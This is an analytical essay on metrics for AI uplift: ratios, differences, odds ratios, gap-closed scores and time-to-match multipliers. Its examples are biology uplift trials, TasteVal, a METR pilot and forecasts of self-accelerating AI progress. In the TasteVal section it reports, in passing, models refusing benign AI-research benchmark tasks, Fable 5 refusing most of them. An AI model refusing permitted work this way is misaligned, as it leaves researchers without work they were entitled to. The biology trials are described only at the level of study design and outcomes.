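Suppose the rubric had ten extra marks that everyone earned, perhaps for handing in a legible plan. The control group would have 35 marks and the Opus 4 group 73, out of 110. The ratio falls from 2.5 to 2.1, although nobody's plan has changed. The difference is still 38 marks. The share of the gap is still 38/75, or 51%, because the ceiling has moved up by ten as well. (If the company then converted the marks to percentages of 110, the difference would shrink to 34.5 points, while the share would stay at 51%.)

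The ratio needs a true zero, which a rubric rarely has. A score of 0 means only that a plan earned none of the listed marks, and another rubric would list different ones. The share needs a ceiling rather than a true zero. All three figures need equal steps, so that a mark near the bottom of the rubric is worth as much as one near the top.

Equal steps are doubtful here because one serious mistake can ruin an otherwise good plan. Take a project with five steps that all have to succeed, and treat the average mark as the chance of getting each step right. If the steps are independent, the chance of overall success is

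control: 0.25⁵ = 0.1%

with Opus 4: 0.63⁵ = 9.9%

The difference is now about 10 points instead of 38, and the ratio is about 100 instead of 2.5. A ratio of marks can therefore be a very poor guide to a ratio of successes. These figures don't estimate the real risk, since nobody knows whether a rubric mark corresponds to a chance of success.

In the actual trial, every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. If one such failure is enough to make a plan fail, the success rate was 0% in every group. The difference between groups is then zero, and the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

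As with the school tests, one could report the chance that a random member of the Opus 4 group outscores a random member of the control group, which depends only on the order of the scores. If the ± figures are standard deviations and the scores are roughly normal, that chance is 98%. But it doesn't show whether the better plans were good enough to matter.

### A threshold that can move out of reach

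Anthropic's threat analysis indicated that an uplift of 5× or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk, and that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep risk acceptable. "Raw uplift" presumably means the difference, so 0.8 would be 80 points.

Nobody can score above 100%, so if the control group scores b, the ratio can't exceed 1/b. It can reach a threshold of R only if b is at most 1/R. The next table gives the score an assisted group would need at different control scores.

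| Control score | Needed for 2.8× | Needed for 5× | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 50% | 10 |
| 20% | 56% | 100% | 5 |
| 25% | 70% | Impossible | 4 |
| 40% | Impossible | Impossible | 2.5 |

The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4×, or 75 points. Both upper thresholds were therefore impossible to reach, whatever the assisted plans scored. If a control group scores above 36%, the lower threshold can't be reached either, and a model that helped everyone get full marks would count as acceptable.

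The ten free marks would have a similar effect. On the published scores, the Opus 4 group needed 70% to reach 2.8× and fell seven points short. With the free marks, it would have needed 98 marks and scored 73.

Anthropic considered 2.53× close enough to the 2.8× threshold that it couldn't rule out a dangerous level of help, and released Opus 4 with stricter protections. It also described written plans as a much weaker proxy for real-world risk, and said that using a similar threshold for them was meant to be conservative. The threshold is conservative if good plans are much easier to produce than working weapons. But a ratio of marks can also understate a change in the chance of success, as the five-step example shows.

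### Why a series of ratios isn't a trend

Suppose a company tests a model, and plans written with its help score 50% against the control group's 20%, an uplift of 2.5×. The next year, plans written with a better model score 63%, but the new control group scores 30%, so the reported uplift falls to 2.1× even though the assisted plans have improved.

A shift of this size could happen by chance. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 13 points, the difference between two control groups of nine people each has a standard error of about 6 points. Control groups may also improve for real reasons, such as better search engines or more capable recruits. Anthropic defines its baseline as what people could do with the tools available in 2023. That definition is fixed, but each new trial still needs new people to estimate the baseline.

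The rubric can also change. Anthropic reports an uplift of 1.53× for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, measured with an updated rubric. Differences and shares of the gap are no more robust to such changes. If the control group in the second trial had scored 45%, the better model would have had a difference of 18 points and a 33% share of the gap, compared with 30 points and 38% for the first model.

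It is safer to test models side by side against one control group. Opus 4's uplift was 38/17, or 2.2 times Sonnet 4's when measured in points. This figure doesn't depend on the ceiling or on free marks, though it still depends on the control score and on equal steps. The control score does cancel out of a direct comparison of the two assisted groups, which puts Opus 4 21 points ahead. (Anthropic used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released.)

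### How developers report uplift in 2026

Few companies had published anything comparable by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

Anthropic included two biology uplift trials in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card, participants in the virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. A count of failures has a true zero, so the drop can meaningfully be expressed as 35% fewer failures. But if a single failure is enough to ruin a plan, reducing the number from seven to four doesn't make the plan more useful.

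For Claude Mythos 5, released later in the year, Anthropic summarised its conclusion as a judgement about two levels of capability. It treated the model as able to help with known weapons. It judged that the model did not reach the higher level, which concerns new weapons, but called this much less clear than for earlier models. Such a judgement can take account of evidence that doesn't fit on one scale, and it can't become arithmetically impossible to reach, but outsiders can't recalculate it with a different baseline.

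The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two other forms. Many of the charts in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, give a model's score relative to an expert's. On a set of open-ended questions where biologists with PhDs scored 38%, the best models did up to 60% better. That means a score of about 61%, which is 23 points above the experts and closes 37% of the gap between them and full marks. As with Anthropic's ratio, the maximum depends on the baseline. A model could beat the 38% baseline by as much as 163%, but on one of AISI's image-based tests the experts scored 64%, so no model can do more than 56% better.

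For its trial with people, AISI instead reported an odds ratio. Non-experts writing laboratory protocols with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). As of late November 2026, AISI's blog listed no newer biology uplift trial among its posts for the year.

### Odds are not chances

If p is the chance of success, the odds are p/(1 − p). A 50% chance means odds of 1, and an 80% chance means odds of 4. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's.

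Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AI made people "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol. AISI's figure was an odds ratio of 4.7, which is close to the ratio of the success rates only if feasible protocols were very rare. If 10% of the internet group succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 34% succeeded with AI, or 3.4 times as many. If 50% of the internet group succeeded, 82% would have succeeded with AI, or 1.6 times as many. AISI gave the odds ratio without the two success rates, so readers can't tell how many times more likely people were to succeed with AI.

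The same confusion can arise inside a study. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult questions and computer-based tasks, with or without AI models. They wrote that the models made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4.

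Odds ratios have an advantage over ordinary ratios because they have no maximum. If Anthropic's 25% and 63% had been success rates, the odds ratio would have been 5.1, just above a threshold of 5. The ordinary ratio could never reach that threshold, because even a 100% success rate is only 4 times 25%. Odds ratios also treat success and failure alike, so swapping the two turns an odds ratio of 4 into 1/4. But few people think in odds, and readers may take "times" to mean a ratio of chances.

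Zhang and colleagues also compared novices with experts on two tests, and which test showed the larger uplift depends on the measure. On a virology test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, while experts scored 31.0%. The uplift was larger for virology as a ratio (5.4 against 4.0), but larger for pathogens as a difference (31 points against 23) and as a share of the gap between unaided novices and experts (150% against 132%).

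The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI models, so scores above 100% on that last measure don't mean that the novices had become better biologists than the experts. As with the Atari tester, readers need to know how long the experts had and what help was available before they can use the experts' score as a reference point.

### Counting people who finish

Laboratory trials test whether the work succeeded, rather than relying on a marker's judgement. The research organisation Active Site ran the largest so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence.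 The main outcome was finishing the three core tasks.

Five of the 76 people in the internet group did so, as did four of the 77 in the AI group. The table compares this result with growing cells, the most successful individual task, and with the average accuracy in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

| Result | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio | Share of gap to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
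| Accuracy on questions and computer tasks | about 5% | about 17% | 12 points | 3.4 | 4.2 | 13% |
| Three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 | 0.78 | −1.5% |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5 points | 1.25 | 1.8 | 30% |

The first and last rows have almost the same difference, but their ratios are 3.4 and 1.25. With a control rate of 55.3%, the ratio for growing cells couldn't have exceeded 1.8. The share of the gap in this row is the proportional reduction in failures, from 44.7% of people to 31.2%. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), although it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

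The ratio for the three core tasks, 0.79, is very imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and one more success in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 0.99. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated a ratio of 1.4 for a typical task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They can't rule out a harmful effect or a doubling, but a fivefold increase looks unlikely for mid-2025 models used in this way.

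The trial was imprecise because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A survey of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both pairs of figures imply that AI would roughly double the success rate, and both were much too high even for the control group. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* had the same problem, because nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

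Tasks that are too easy are also a problem. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory trial the company ran with eight people in 2024. The trial showed no uplift, but the internet-only group did surprisingly well, which left little room for improvement.

### Rubric marks or completed steps?

A completion rate has a true zero, so "twice as many people finished" has a plain meaning. But the rate doesn't count partial progress, so Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 stages and counted how many people reached each one. The count was higher in the AI group at 21 of the 22 stages. The exception was the last stage of one task.

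They then fitted a model that uses only the order of the stages, so they didn't have to decide how much each stage was worth. It gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. Rubric marks would probably have shown uplift in this trial too, even though no more people completed the core tasks with AI than without it. This is the reverse of the five-step example, where marks rose only moderately although successes rose hugely.

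Pass/fail results depend on human choices as well. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task to a fifth of its original level after the trial ended, but before they knew who had been in which group. The change was reasonable because the materials they had supplied made the original mark unrealistic, but a different pass mark could have given a different success rate.

Intermediate steps leave more room for interpretation. At one step, Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials because their requests included the right ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could work. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate for the remaining, hands-on part is 21% by the first count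 and could be as high as 41% by the second. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

AISI's protocol trial combines the two approaches. Graders score each protocol out of 10, and a score below 5 means it lacks something essential. AISI then tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check the scores. This gives the pass mark a practical meaning that the rest of the scale lacks, because raising a protocol's score from 4 to 5 can make it usable, while raising another's from 8 to 9 may change little. Other developers could check their rubrics in the same way with harmless procedures.

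### Which number suits which question

The difference in success rates is the right number for estimating how many more people would succeed. If 1,000 people make an attempt, four more succeed whether the rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 50% to 50.4%. The ratio of the new rate to the old one is 5 in the first case and 1.008 in the second.

The ratio is more useful to someone who already has an estimate of the existing risk and wants to know what to multiply it by. But it divides by the control group's success rate, which is usually tiny and poorly known for dangerous tasks. If the control group has no successes, the ratio is undefined, though the difference can still be calculated.

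A share of the gap suits a rubric better than a ratio does, because marks that every plan gets don't affect it. But a plan with full marks might still fail in a laboratory. Using an expert's score as the ceiling gives the number a more familiar meaning, but the number then depends on which expert is chosen and the conditions they work under.

One of the laboratory trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), argues that the control group's success rate is among the trial's most useful results, because experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided. Knowing that rate will help people judge an uplift of, say, 15 percentage points in a future trial. An extra 15 points would more than triple the 6.6% who finished the core tasks in this trial's control group, but would raise the 55.3% who managed to grow cells by only about a quarter.

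Such trials are slow. This one took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four leading models came out while it was running. METR's author suggests running one about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release. As with the speedrun, publishing the raw results (here, the number of people and successes in each group) lets readers calculate the measure they need. Some trials measure uplift as time saved instead, which requires deciding what counts as the same result.

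## TasteVal and METR's fixed-task pilot: comparing the time or compute needed to match a score

Hours have a true zero, unlike rubric marks, so researchers can divide the time one party takes to reach a chosen result by the time another party takes to reach it. TasteVal, a benchmark of research judgement released in October 2026, uses this time-to-match ratio as its main measure.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their benchmark supplies the problems, so it tests only the other two. It measures how well the research turns out, unlike the similarly named TASTE, which compared models' opinions of research proposals with people's.

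### Eight tasks and one coder

TasteVal has eight tasks from AI development, such as choosing training data, modelling people's preferences and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that solutions don't end up in models' training data, but they published a similar task that isn't in TasteVal. In that task, the researcher gets about five billion tokens (word fragments) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and picks 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the model's average loss across the languages.

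The AI model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 writes all the code, runs it on a single H100 processor and reports the result. The same agent is used in every run, so differences in the final scores should come mostly from the choice of experiments. Each run can use 40 hours of active processor time and 120 hours in total.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six runs per task. They recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coding agent and budgets but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

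Separating the researcher from the coder could have hurt the models' performance. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs, and it did about as well as when the jobs were split.

### Two measures of the same run

The performance multiplier is a gap-closed score. If y is a run's final score on hidden test data, n is the score of a naive solution and e is the best expert's final score, then

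P = (y − n) / (e − n)

The naive solution scores 0 and the expert scores 1. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks so that the best achievable score is far above the expert's, and they don't clip scores above 1.

The compute multiplier compares hours instead of scores. Let s* be the lower of the two final scores, the model's or the expert's. Then

M = (expert's hours to reach s*) / (model's hours to reach s*)

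The comparison uses the time at which the run with the higher final score first reached s*, and counts the other run as having used its full 40-hour budget.

If a model matches the expert's final score after 20 hours and finishes at P = 1.5, its compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If it instead finishes at the score the expert reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

The table gives both measures for eight of the models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

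| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
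| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose intervals lie entirely above the expert's score of 1. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight tasks, but limiting the comparison to the other seven for all participants barely changes Opus 5.5's compute multiplier (2.25).

Opus 4.8 comes out slightly ahead of the expert on performance but behind on compute. A single run compared directly with the expert could not give both results, because a run that finishes above the expert's score must have passed it within 40 hours. The disagreement comes from averaging. For performance, Jaffe and Sherburn take the arithmetic mean over the runs on each task, counting runs below the naive solution as 0, and then the geometric mean over tasks. For compute, they use geometric means throughout.

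Suppose one run finishes at 1.3, which matches the expert's score after 25 hours, and another finishes at 0.8, which the expert reached after 16 hours. The average performance is 1.05, but the compute multipliers are 1.6 and 0.4, with a geometric mean of 0.8.

### A fast trend and a slow one

Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the leading models' results against their release dates. The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier came from the same runs, but it doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8).

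Tests for a change of trend showed a clear break in the compute multiplier at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, but no significant break in the performance multiplier (p = 0.12). This doesn't prove that performance grew at a constant rate, since a modest acceleration could easily go unnoticed with 17 models. But from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose by a factor of 8.2 and the performance multiplier by a factor of only 1.6.

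Both trends can be correct if an expert's progress slows during a task. In an invented example, four models are released at equal intervals, each scoring 25% higher than the one before. The expert improves quickly at the start of the task and then more slowly.

| Model | Final score (P) | Hours the expert needed for that score | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 6 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.64 | 9 | 0.225 |
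| C | 0.80 | 16 | 0.40 |
| D | 1.00 | 40 | 1.00 |

The performance multiplier grows by 25% each time. The compute multiplier grows by 50%, then 78%, then 150%, because each improvement took the expert longer than the last.

More generally, if a model finishes below the expert with a score of P, then M = T(P)/40, where T(P) is the number of hours the expert took to reach P. If working 1% longer near that point raises the expert's score by ε%, a 1% rise in P raises M by about (1/ε)%. Where the expert's curve is flat, ε is small, so a small rise in P raises M a lot.

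The published doubling times roughly indicate how flat the curves would have to be. Before the break, the compute multiplier doubled in 14.0 months, while the performance multiplier grew by about 94% (2^(14.0/14.6) = 1.94). After the break, the compute multiplier doubled in 3.0 months, while the performance multiplier grew by only 15%.

Jaffe and Sherburn's results with smaller budgets fit this explanation. Cutting every run off early moves the comparison to a part of the curve where progress is usually still fast, so the two trends should be closer together. As the budget shrank, the compute multiplier's doubling time after the break did get longer, and the performance multiplier's got shorter, from 14.6 months at 40 hours to 10.5 months at 5 hours. The evidence is weak, though, because the intervals are wide.

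### A scale made of the expert's hours

The compute multiplier for a pair of runs does not depend on the maximum score. It also stays the same under any order-preserving change of scale, unlike all the gap-closed scores in the earlier cases.

To see why, let f be any relabelling of the scores that keeps their order. If the two runs end at a and b, the lower final score changes from min(a, b) to f(min(a, b)), and the same run is still behind. The other run first reaches the new value at the same time as it first reached the old one. Neither number of hours changes, so M doesn't change either. This still holds after averaging over runs and tasks, because the averages combine ratios of hours rather than scores.

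For a model that finishes below the expert, the compute multiplier is itself a gap-closed score if we replace each score with the number of hours the expert needed to reach it. The starting point is then 0 and the expert's final result is 40. The expert took 16 hours to reach Model C's final score, so Model C has closed 16/40, or 40%, of the gap, and its compute multiplier is 0.40. On this scale, two gains are equal if the expert needed the same number of hours to make each.

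The performance multiplier's doubling time, by contrast, depends on the units of the task's score and on the naive solution. If a model scores 50 points and its successor scores 80, performance has grown by 60% when the naive solution scores 0. If the naive solution scores 20, the two models are 30 and 60 points above it, so performance has doubled.

The expert's final score, on the other hand, hardly affects the trend in performance. Raising it on one task multiplies every model's result there by the same factor, which cancels when one calculates growth. (This fails only on tasks where none of a model's runs beat the naive solution, since Jaffe and Sherburn record 0.01 for those, and for models that skipped the task.)

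### The expert's curve

Jaffe and Sherburn found large differences in how experts progress, so expert progress is not a consistent scale. With 24 experts and eight tasks, the reference on each task is the best of about three attempts, and one luckier or more skilful expert could have changed it considerably.

Plateaus make this worse. Suppose an expert reached 0.79 after 10 hours and then made no progress until hour 30, when a new idea brought the score to 0.81. A model that finishes at 0.785 gets a compute multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25, while one that finishes at 0.80 gets 30/40, or 0.75, even though their performance multipliers differ by less than 2%.

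The published intervals don't include this uncertainty. Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and the models' runs but kept the reference curves fixed, so the true interval around Opus 5.5's 2.30 is probably wider than 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison disadvantages the models in one respect, because it compares the average of a model's six runs with the best human attempt.

The compute multiplier also depends on the rule that counts the weaker run as having used its whole budget. A model might reach its final score after 15 hours and make no progress in the remaining 25. If the expert reached that score after 5 hours, the multiplier is 5/40, or 0.125, although the model took only three times as long as the expert. Jaffe and Sherburn report that older models such as o1 often struggled to improve much on their first solutions, so the rule probably affects them most. The rule can be defended because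 the model had those hours and couldn't do anything useful with them, but the result then measures persistence as well as speed.

### Models far from the expert

A direct comparison with the expert works only for models of roughly similar ability. If the expert's first scored solution took two hours, every model that finishes below that solution gets 2/40, or 0.05, no matter how far below it finishes.

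A similar problem affects models that match the expert. A model that does so after 20 hours gets a multiplier of 2 whether it then stops improving or goes on to triple the expert's score. The multiplier has no set maximum, but in practice the length of an experiment limits it. If training a good solution takes two hours, no model can match the expert in less than that, so the multiplier can't exceed 20.

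Jaffe and Sherburn reduce these problems by using GPT-4, the human experts and Opus 5 as references. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, assigning the experts the same date as Opus 4.8. They then convert the results into expert units, using models they can measure against two references.

For example, suppose an intermediate model has a multiplier of 2 against GPT-4 and 0.08 against the experts. The experts are then 2/0.08, or 25, times as efficient as GPT-4. If an older model has a multiplier of 1.5 against GPT-4, its multiplier against the experts is 1.5/25, or 0.06.

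This conversion assumes that the experts are 25 times as efficient as GPT-4 at every score. If the experts' lead grows as the work gets harder, the factor depends on which models serve as the bridge. The factor also varies up to ninefold between tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn estimate it separately for each task.

Opus 5.5's figure of 2.30 is one of these converted results. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model with Opus 5 and then converted the result, so the figure doesn't mean that Opus 5.5 typically reached the expert's score after 17 hours (40/2.3). The extra reference only partly solves the problem at the top. Fable 5.1 has a higher compute multiplier than Opus 5 (1.72 against 1.29), but its final results were slightly worse.

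### How firm are the three months?

Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the analysis with many variations. They compared every model directly with the experts, chained the comparison through every model, changed the rule for choosing intermediate models and left out the newest releases. For each variation, they refitted the trend to 1,000 random redraws of the data. The median doubling time after the break was always between 2.5 and 3.0 months.

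The break was also fairly stable. It appeared in at least 91% of redraws under every variation except leaving out the two newest models, where it appeared in 82%. Its date is less certain. In the main analysis, the break fell at GPT-5.2 in only 48% of redraws, though in most of the others it fell at a nearby release.

The earlier trend is much less certain. Only six of the 17 models in the fit came out before GPT-5.2, and the interval for the 14.0-month doubling time runs from 6.6 to 54 months.

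Shorter budgets barely changed the ranking of the models, and Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for every budget from 10 to 40 hours. None of these checks used new tasks, new experts or a different coding agent. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that changing any of these can alter both the multipliers and the doubling time.

### Which hours count

Hours have a true zero, but the multiplier still depends on when timing starts and which hours count. The experts spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before they began, and that time isn't counted. If a fair count added 10 hours to both sides, a multiplier of 40/20 = 2 would fall to 50/30, or about 1.67.

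TasteVal's clock also leaves out the compute a model uses to think, so a model can think more to reduce the number of experiments it needs. Opus 5 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. In another test, Jaffe and Sherburn made it keep thinking while each experiment ran, for up to 200,000 tokens. This raised its efficiency by a further 38%, though the interval includes zero, and increased the total cost by 53%.

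Measuring cost in dollars would change the comparison with people far more. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's pay. A model that needs the full 40 hours to match the expert has a compute multiplier of 1, but at those average costs it costs about a thirtieth as much.

Which resource to count depends on what is scarce. A laboratory with plenty of researchers and too few processors cares about processor hours. A small company that pays much more per hour for researchers than for rented processors would learn more from the costs.

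### Predicting an experiment's result

TasteVal also contains an ordinary gap-closed score with a measured limit. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same run. They divided each error by the typical change between consecutive scores in that run and capped the normalised error at 2.

Forecasting by repeating the previous score gives an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would make errors, because the same experiment doesn't give the same result twice. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this minimum error at 0.211 by running 24 of the experiments nine times each. They report that models have closed half of the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, which corresponds to an error of about 0.41.

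Both the baseline and the limit are open to question. If the baseline predicts the best score so far instead of the previous score, its error is 0.561 and the models have closed about 43% of the gap. The limit is probably too low, because the repeats didn't include differences in how the coding agent might implement the same description. If the real limit were 0.25, the models would have closed 55% of the gap from the original baseline.

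### People working with two different models

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) uses a time-to-match ratio for people who work with AI. All participants in this pilot had to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time.

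People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours, so their work was sped up by a factor of 8/4.4, or about 1.8. This factor is different from the speed-up of the script.

METR didn't need to know the script's fastest possible running time, as it would for a gap-closed score. Comparing two individual attempts would also give the same ratio whether researchers measure the script in seconds or in runs per hour. For groups, the ratio can depend on the unit if they average the results first. Suppose two people using the older model have scripts that take 60 and 20 minutes after eight hours of work, while two people using the newer model have scripts that take 40 and 38 minutes after four hours. The newer model's group has already caught up on average time (39 minutes against 40), but not on average speed (1.54 runs per hour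 against 2).

The 1.8 compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI. Trials that include a group without AI have become difficult to run, because many developers no longer want to work that way. In February, METR (2026) suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, to improve compliance and reduce the selection problems this reluctance causes. Giving everyone an AI model and a fixed task avoids asking anyone to work without AI.

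As with TasteVal's chain of references, such results can be multiplied together only if the ratios stay the same at every level of performance. For example, suppose a later pilot found that people with a newer model worked 1.5 times as fast as people with Fable 5. Under that assumption, people with the newer model would work 2.7 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6.

TasteVal suggests a larger difference between similar models. There, Fable 5.1 was 4.3 times as efficient as Opus 4.6 (1.72/0.40). But TasteVal counts processor hours, and its models worked without a person's judgement. A person may make up for some of the weaker model's mistakes, which would narrow the difference. (Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test Fable 5 itself, because it refused most of their tasks.)

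The pilot covers only one task, and TasteVal's multipliers often differ between tasks by orders of magnitude, so 1.8 is a poor guide to research in general. METR publishes the result as a research note, its category for unpolished updates that get less review than its research posts and don't necessarily reflect the views of METR as a whole. For now, the pilot is more useful as a test of the method than as an estimate of uplift.

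### What the forecasts assume

Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into two existing models of how AI might speed up its own development. Both models use the rate at which research taste improves as AI becomes more capable. Jaffe and Sherburn measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point rise on the index (interval 3.1 to 8.8).

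The first is the AI Futures Model, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. With Kokotajlo's own settings, taste doubles about every 8 points, and 51% of simulations lead to a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste alone makes AI progress faster and faster. With TasteVal's figure of 4.6 points per doubling, the share rises to 88%, and the median date for artificial superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028.

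These results hold only if the recent pace continues. Doubling every 3.0 months would multiply efficiency by 16 in a year, but even over that one year, the interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months gives a factor of anywhere from about 5 to about 130.

Jaffe and Sherburn also assume that skills they didn't measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve just as quickly, and that the pace is the same in leading laboratories, which run many large experiments at once. TasteVal uses one processor and runs one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same hardware, not that a laboratory could do the same work in the same time with half the hardware.

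Real research problems also rarely come with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. If both models really lose about half their efficiency, their multipliers would be lower in messier research, but the doubling time would stay the same.

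Progress could slow if it comes to depend on new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final solutions, and it found no component that wasn't already in the research literature. The experts' solutions had no new components either. Most of them combined known methods, which was evidently enough for these tasks.

A forecaster also has to decide how much progress extra compute produces. In the invented example, going from 16 to 40 hours multiplied the expert's compute by 2.5 but raised the score by only 25%. When returns are diminishing like this, a compute multiplier of 2.5 corresponds to much less than 2.5 times the progress.

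The second forecasting exercise partly accounts for this. It uses an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in which AI progress becomes self-sustaining if each point on the index raises research effort by more than 0.154 on a logarithmic scale. They had estimated an increase of about 0.09 per point, not counting research taste. A doubling every 4.6 points would raise effective experimental compute by (ln 2)/4.6, or 0.151, per point. The interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points gives increases of 0.22 to 0.08.

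The gain applies only to the share of research spending that goes on experiments directed by AI, so one can't simply add 0.151 to 0.09. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that a fully automated laboratory would pass the threshold under most of Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions about the returns to better researchers. A laboratory that still spends a third of its research budget on human researchers would pass only if those returns are in the upper half of the assumed range, and it wouldn't pass at all if experiments take more than about 30% of the spending.

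## Capability indexes and training loss: measuring acceleration without a natural unit

The forecasts based on TasteVal measured AI progress in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. These points have no ceiling and, unlike hours, no true zero. Researchers can still calculate a slope ratio, which is the rate of improvement in one period divided by the rate in another. METR published two of these ratios in November 2026. Anthropic's models appear to have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, appears to have been falling about seven times as fast as before.

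### One scale for models and benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years. The tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely too easy by the time of GPT-4, and most of today's tests would be pointless for GPT-2. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the Epoch AI paper behind the index, joins old and new tests with item response theory, the method that school testers use to compare pupils who answered different questions. Each AI model gets a capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

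score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D scores 50%. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty scores 73% and one 20 points above it scores 88%. The values of C, D and a are those that best fit all the known results. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if other models' results link their tests.

The predictions depend only on a(C − D), so replacing every C and D by kC + m and kD + m, and every a by a/k, leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. The results therefore can't determine the zero or the unit, and somebody has to choose them. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers evaluate AI, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it fixed them at 0 and 100 instead, OpenAI's o3 would score 85 rather than 147. The claim that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude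 3.5 Sonnet (150/130) is therefore as meaningless as the 3.3% lead on Arena.

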